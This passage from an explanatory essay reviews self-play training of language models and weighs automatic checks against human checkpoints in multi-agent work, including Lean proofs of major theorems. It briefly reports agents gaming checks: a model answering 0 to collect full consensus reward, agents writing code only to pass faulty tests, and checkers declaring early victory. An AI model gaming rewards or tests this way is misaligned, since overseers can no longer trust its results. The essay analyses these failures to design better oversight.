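A correct answer earns 1 point. The reward for setting a task is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all or none succeed. A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points overall, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2.

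A Llama model gained only 3.2 points and occasionally wrote alarming reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". Python checks whether an answer is right but not the reasoning behind it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that training in a closed loop can also make models less safe.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that tasks a model writes for itself add no new information in the strict sense. The model can still learn from them because some problems are much easier to set than to solve. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, for example, but recovering them from the product is slow. A model can therefore use little compute to produce a hard problem with a known answer, then learn from trying to solve it.

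Self-play can still run out of useful problems. According to Liu and colleagues, it often stops producing improvement after a few rounds, and the task-setter in Absolute Zero tended to produce trivial programs like the one it started with. A model learns nothing from solving trivial problems correctly. Liu and colleagues recommend bringing in outside material and giving the model more capacity as training continues.

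### Answers checked by the model's own vote

Many questions have no program that can check the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used majority voting instead. They trained two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If p is the share of the solver's answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

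1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half of the answers match. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns a reward for matching the label.

The researchers had stronger models check the labels. GPT-4o checked 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and Gemini checked a separate set from four rounds. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model.

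| Round | Correct labels, checked by GPT-4o | Correct labels, checked by Gemini | Solver's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

Both checkers show label accuracy falling, though they give different figures for it. Part of the decline came from harder questions. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The third-round solver answered 50.5% of the third round's questions correctly, so the solver was still improving as its labels got worse.

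The share of wrong labels doesn't fully explain when scores fall either. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, whereas the larger model improved until only 48.8% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of model collapse also contributes.

When one model played both roles, the labels were worse in every round and the score peaked after the first round. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but Python supplies its answers. This suggests that using one model for both roles does more harm when the model also judges itself, though the two systems were trained on different tasks.

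*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that training a model on the majority vote among its own answers should help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding answers that match the vote pushes the model towards always giving its most common answer, right or wrong. If a model dates a bridge to 1847 in 60% of its answers and to 1874 in the rest, training makes it always say 1847, even if 1874 is correct. The vote is then no more accurate than a single answer.

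The model can also learn to give the same answer on every attempt without solving the problem. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested a range of rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers, and all of them eventually led to collapse, whatever the settings.

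### Ten rounds of self-play

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a longer test of R-Zero. R-Zero's mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth, when only 2.06% of the labels on valid questions were correct.

Many of the questions were invalid because they contradicted themselves or left out necessary information. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse, since only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter selects questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and they disagree on questions with no right answer as well as on hard ones.

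Li and colleagues tested whether such questions cause harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version included 507 invalid questions, and in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them. The model scored 46.5 after training on the version with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the repaired one. The repairs came from a much stronger model, which may have improved the questions in other ways too.

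The questions also became repetitive, much as conversations can narrow in meaning without retraining. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalises similar wording, but the challenger could avoid the penalty by rephrasing. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion". *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in another run of R-Zero, variety of wording fell sharply in the first 50 training steps and then recovered, mainly because the questions had become much longer.

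Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the original model to look for repeated ones. It reached its highest score, 51.9, in the tenth round. By then, about 95% of its questions were valid, but only 54.7% of the labels on them were correct. The solver first learned from questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had marked as valid or invalid, and some of those examples were reused in its training in every round, so R-Quest is not a fully closed loop.

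### A little outside data

Human examples can also stabilize a system that votes on its own answers. Yu and colleagues added a small set of human-written questions and answers to R-Zero's design, using them to guide the challenger and as part of the solver's training. They compared this system, R-Few, with three others on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| System | Source of the correct answers | Outside data | Average score, 4B model | Average score, 8B model |
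|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | – | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | The model's majority answer | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | None | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | A large document collection | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | The majority answer and human answers | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |

Absolute Zero scored slightly below R-Zero, so its reliable check did not produce larger gains in the short run. However, it was trained on code, while these tests cover other subjects. Yu and colleagues also took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from an earlier study. The two systems with outside data did best. The larger R-Few model scored slightly above a model trained on the full set of 232,000 examples, though the smaller one did not.

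A system can also start with some correct answers and label existing questions instead of inventing new ones. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's labels became more accurate over three rounds of such training. That fits the evidence that R-Zero's labels got worse partly because its questions kept changing.

Access to outside material doesn't guarantee steady progress. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gave a self-play system a search engine, and the system gained little or nothing after the second round. *MM-Zero* (2026), in which a model writes code to draw images and then answers questions about them, was still improving in its fifth round. R-Zero also looked successful until its third round, so ten-round tests of Absolute Zero and R-Few would show more about their stability than further comparisons of early scores.

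## Can automatic checks take the place of a human checkpoint?

In self-play training, results depended heavily on how the program checked the answers. Checking matters just as much when the weights stay fixed and agents have a long job to finish. Suppose a pipeline has 200 steps, each step goes wrong 1% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. By the compounding formula, only 13% of runs finish without a mistake. Now suppose a checker follows each step and catches and repairs a share c of the mistakes. The chance of a clean run becomes

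(1 − e × (1 − c))^n

where e is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps.

| What follows each step | Errors left per step | Clean runs over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 13% |
| A checker that catches 45% of mistakes | 0.55% | 33% |
| A checker that catches 90% | 0.1% | 82% |
| Two checkers that each catch 90% and have unrelated blind spots | 0.01% | 98% |
| A checker that catches 90% but spoils 1 in 200 correct steps | 0.6% | 30% |

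The 45% checker could be a copy of the model that did the work. Suppose half of the model's mistakes come from blind spots that the copy shares. If the copy misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, it catches 45% of all mistakes. The last row shows the effect of a checker that "corrects" things that were right, as agents often did in debates.

The same formula applies whether the checker is a program, a model or a person, so a human checkpoint is useful to the extent that the person catches mistakes the other checks miss.

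### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER, which used automatic checks to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. The leading models of the time, working alone, usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

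MAKER combines three methods:

1. Each agent makes a single move. It reads the current position and returns a move and the position that results, which the program passes to the next agent.
2. For each move, the program collects answers from separate calls to the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
3. The program throws away replies with warning signs, such as a broken format, instead of repairing them. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a formatting mistake may mean the reasoning went wrong too.

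If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this formula to a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a clean run over 2^20 − 1 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
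| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely. At a lead of four, the program needs only slightly more than four answers per move on average. The short context probably helps too, since an agent that never reads earlier moves can't continue a pattern of earlier mistakes the way the models did in the running-sum experiment.

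Meyerson and colleagues state two conditions for the method. Someone must divide the task into steps beforehand, and the right answer to each step must be at least as likely as any wrong one. If a model is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, requiring a lead of four votes lowers its accuracy to 16%.

A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose it to test execution over many steps, which is fair. But few jobs can be divided into a million small steps that each have one clearly correct answer.

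### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics allows a stronger check than voting. A mathematician or an agent can write a proof in the programming language Lean precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Lean will reject a faulty proof even if the agents who wrote it misunderstood each other or lost track of the plan.

In August 2026, dozens of agents used Lean to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, which produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

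The agents also reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and these reviews were less reliable than Lean. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. Unreliable reviews do little harm when a reliable check follows them. Here, Lean would presumably have blocked any proof of the false statement, so catching the error early mainly saved the agents work.

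Even this check had a gap, because the agents' platform, Prove2Me, tested each theorem separately and assumed that the smaller theorems it relied on were true. In principle, two theorems could each depend on the other and both would pass. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the agents therefore warned its human colleagues that the whole proof still needed an independent recheck, including a search for circular arguments, and the proof passed that recheck.

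Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was already working on a Lean proof of the theorem, also compiled the code and ran an independent checker on it. He reports in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the code checks out. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematics library.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of a much longer result, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents rewrote it in 24 days.

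### What people still did

All of these projects involved human preparation, though people did different kinds of work in them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the Fermat proof in which 1,000 agents worked without a researcher directing them.

| Project | Time | Lines of Lean | What people did or supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | 11 days | 13 million | Wrote the one-line goal, built the platform, commented on priorities |
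| Fermat, 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours | One-seventh as many | Supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) from the first run |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million | Supplied an initial blueprint and directed the agents |

Accounts of the first run differ in emphasis. According to Anthropic's timeline, people commented only occasionally and wrote no mathematics beyond the goal, while Martin describes the run as having "direction from a researcher". The timeline also includes a human reviewer's remark about which of two known arguments the proof had followed, so at least one person was reading the mathematics closely.

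The platform was itself a large contribution. Martin reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me solved this with a shared map of which statements were proved and which were ready to work on. An ordinary database was enough for the later team, which started with 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and so had much less planning to do.

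Formalizing the classification needed more people. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them with mathematical roles. The work exposed 34 notable departures from the published record. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which had to be proved by a different route. Lean can show that a published step fails, but someone still has to find another way to prove the result.

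A Chinese project on the same classification, FormaTheoria, has an explicit human checkpoint. 韩 (2026) reports in the news article *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the system pauses its automatic work whenever something is doubtful and hands the case to a person. By August, after about seven months, it had produced more than 994,000 lines of code and four major theorems. It was much slower than Axiom's project, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in speed to the pauses.

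### When the checker is another model

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so developers often ask a second model to check the first. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that such a checker is only as good as its criteria. A model told only to check whether a draft is good will approve it. When work is as hard to judge as to produce, as with a creative idea, the checker may miss the problems too.

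Precise criteria don't guarantee a thorough check. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an "early victory problem", in which a checking agent runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. The guide recommends telling the agent to run the complete set of tests and to try inputs that should fail. An agent that runs code still checks the work against something outside the conversation. Its main advantage is that it needs only the finished product and the requirements, so little information can be lost when the work is passed to it.

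Repeating the work until the checker approves it has a less obvious danger. Suppose a task is so hard that 90% of attempts are wrong, and the checker passes every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts:

- 10 are right, and pass.
- 18 are wrong, and pass.
- 72 are wrong, and go back for another try.

If the loop continues until an answer passes, 64% of accepted answers (18 of every 28) are wrong. The checker rejects four out of five wrong answers, but repeated attempts give wrong answers many chances to pass. On an easy task, where only 10% of attempts are wrong, the same loop returns a right answer 98% of the time.

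Anthropic recommends limiting the number of attempts. When the program reaches the limit, it asks a person or returns its best attempt with a warning. In the hard example, a limit of three attempts sends 37% of tasks to a person, and 64% of the remaining answers, which the check approved, are still wrong. The limit saves money and gives people some of the hard cases, but it doesn't make an approved answer more trustworthy.

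Models also have trouble diagnosing what went wrong in a run. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, asked models to read records of failed agent runs and name the kinds of error in them. One test set was MAST, a collection by Cemri and colleagues of failed runs with labelled errors. On MAST, five open-weight models or model families found on average 6% to 32% of the labelled errors, and only 18% to 30% of the errors they named matched a label. Naming an error is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and stronger models would probably do better. But a developer shouldn't assume that a model can read a long transcript and find most of the mistakes.

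Hou and colleagues found that telling models which errors tend to follow others helped them find more of the labelled errors in four of the five cases, though the best still found only 35%. To test whether one kind of error causes another, they had a model repair the first error, replayed the agent's later reasoning with the tools' outputs unchanged, and checked whether the second error was still there. The links also suggest checking early, since catching a mistake also prevents the errors it would have caused.

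Outright cheating is harder to catch this way, because some agents wrote code only to pass a faulty test and others copied them.

### A goal that is wrong from the start

No check on the steps helps if the agents have the wrong goal. If the goal is right with probability g, the chance of a useful result is

g × (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

If the goal has a 90% chance of being right and a checker catches 90% of mistakes, 74% of the 200-step runs are useful. Checking every step perfectly would raise this only to 90%.

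Lean has the same limit. Suppose someone had left "positive" out of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the agents would eventually discover that they couldn't prove it. But if the person had instead typed "n = 4" in place of "n greater than 2", the statement would be true and much easier to prove, so the agents would have finished early with a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

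A person can check a one-line goal in a minute, and that check makes the other 13 million lines useful. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes longer to check because it names 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If the Lean definition of one family were subtly wrong, the proof could be valid and still fail to establish what group theorists mean by the classification.

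Many goals are harder to write down than either theorem. "An enjoyable game" has no definition that a program could test, and the game-building swarms wrote plenty of code but poor games. Buzzard points out that number theorists were already sure Fermat's Last Theorem was true, and part of his own project is to write a document that helps people explore a modern proof. The agents' proof met the goal they had, but that goal did not require the proof to be readable.

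The goal can also change during a run. In the email experiment described earlier, a summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. A person who had approved the original request would not have known about the change.

### How much can a person check?

A person's catch rate depends on how much they read and how many of the mistakes in it they notice. Someone who reads half the requests, notices 90% of the mistakes in those and approves the rest unread catches 45% overall. This is no better than the copy with shared blind spots, although the person's misses are unrelated to the model's. The approval log won't show which requests the person read.

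Reviewers are likely to approve work without reading it because there is so much of it. If a team of agents asks for 200 approvals a day and each takes three minutes to consider properly, the reviewer needs ten hours. One person reading 500 lines an hour full-time would need about 14 years to read the first Fermat proof. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems. Anthropic likewise notes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

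Careful experts miss errors too. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification over several decades, and the Lean project still found misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions in their published work. 韩 reports that one important gap stayed open for more than 20 years, until mathematicians filled it with two volumes totalling 1,220 pages. Readers of a proof often correct a misprint in their heads and move on, leaving it for the next reader.

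The human reviewers got the main point right, since the theorem was true. They could judge whether an argument made sense as a whole even when a table had a wrong entry. This suggests dividing the work so that programs check the details and people check whether the approach and the result match what was wanted.

### Where a person adds most

A simple rule helps to decide where to put a checkpoint. A review is worth its cost if

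q × h × L > R

where q is the chance that the work is still wrong after the automatic checks, h is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer would catch, L is the loss that a mistake would cause, and R is the cost of the review.

Suppose the bridge leaflet has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, and a reviewer who charges £10 would catch 80% of such mistakes. If an agent is about to order a £2,000 print run, the £10 review saves £80 on average. If the leaflet is a draft that someone will read again next week, a mistake might cost £20 to fix, so the same review saves only 80p on average. It is therefore worth having a checkpoint before an action that nobody can undo, even if a draft of the same text doesn't need one.

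The goal deserves a checkpoint because a mistake in it affects every later step. If a checker leaves a 0.1% error rate at each step of the earlier 200-step pipeline, a perfect review of one step improves the chance of success by about 0.1%. If the goal has a 10% chance of being wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of such mistakes, reviewing it raises the chance that the goal is right from 90% to 99%. That improves the chance of success by 10%, about 100 times as much as reviewing one step. For the same reason, a second look is worthwhile whenever software summarises the instructions or one agent passes the job to another.

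**Work that only a person can judge** needs a human check before much of the budget is gone. Someone who tried the swarms' game after the first hour would probably have noticed that it was unplayable, with 11 hours left to fix it. The reviewer needs to see a working sample, because a progress report would have listed hundreds of merged changes without revealing the problem.

These checkpoints also require much less reading. If only 10 of the day's 200 requests involve the goal or an irreversible action, the reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours.

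Anthropic's coordination guide recommends bringing in a person mainly when an automatic loop gets stuck, and FormaTheoria does so when its system detects a doubtful case. Both rules save people's time, but they depend on the system detecting a problem. Agents that all miss the same error will agree with each other, pass their own checks and never ask for help. The buyer agents that started to speak as sellers still mostly completed their tasks, so a check on task completion would have missed most of these cases. A human checkpoint at a fixed place, such as before every payment, brings in a person even when the agents have no doubts.

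Reid and colleagues add that no rule for placing checkpoints can get around the fact that an organisation can stop only its own agents. They distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent from those in which several organisations share rules, and from open networks with no central authority. A company can pause its own pipeline before any step, but when its agent deals with another company's agent, its last dependable checkpoint comes before its agent commits to anything.
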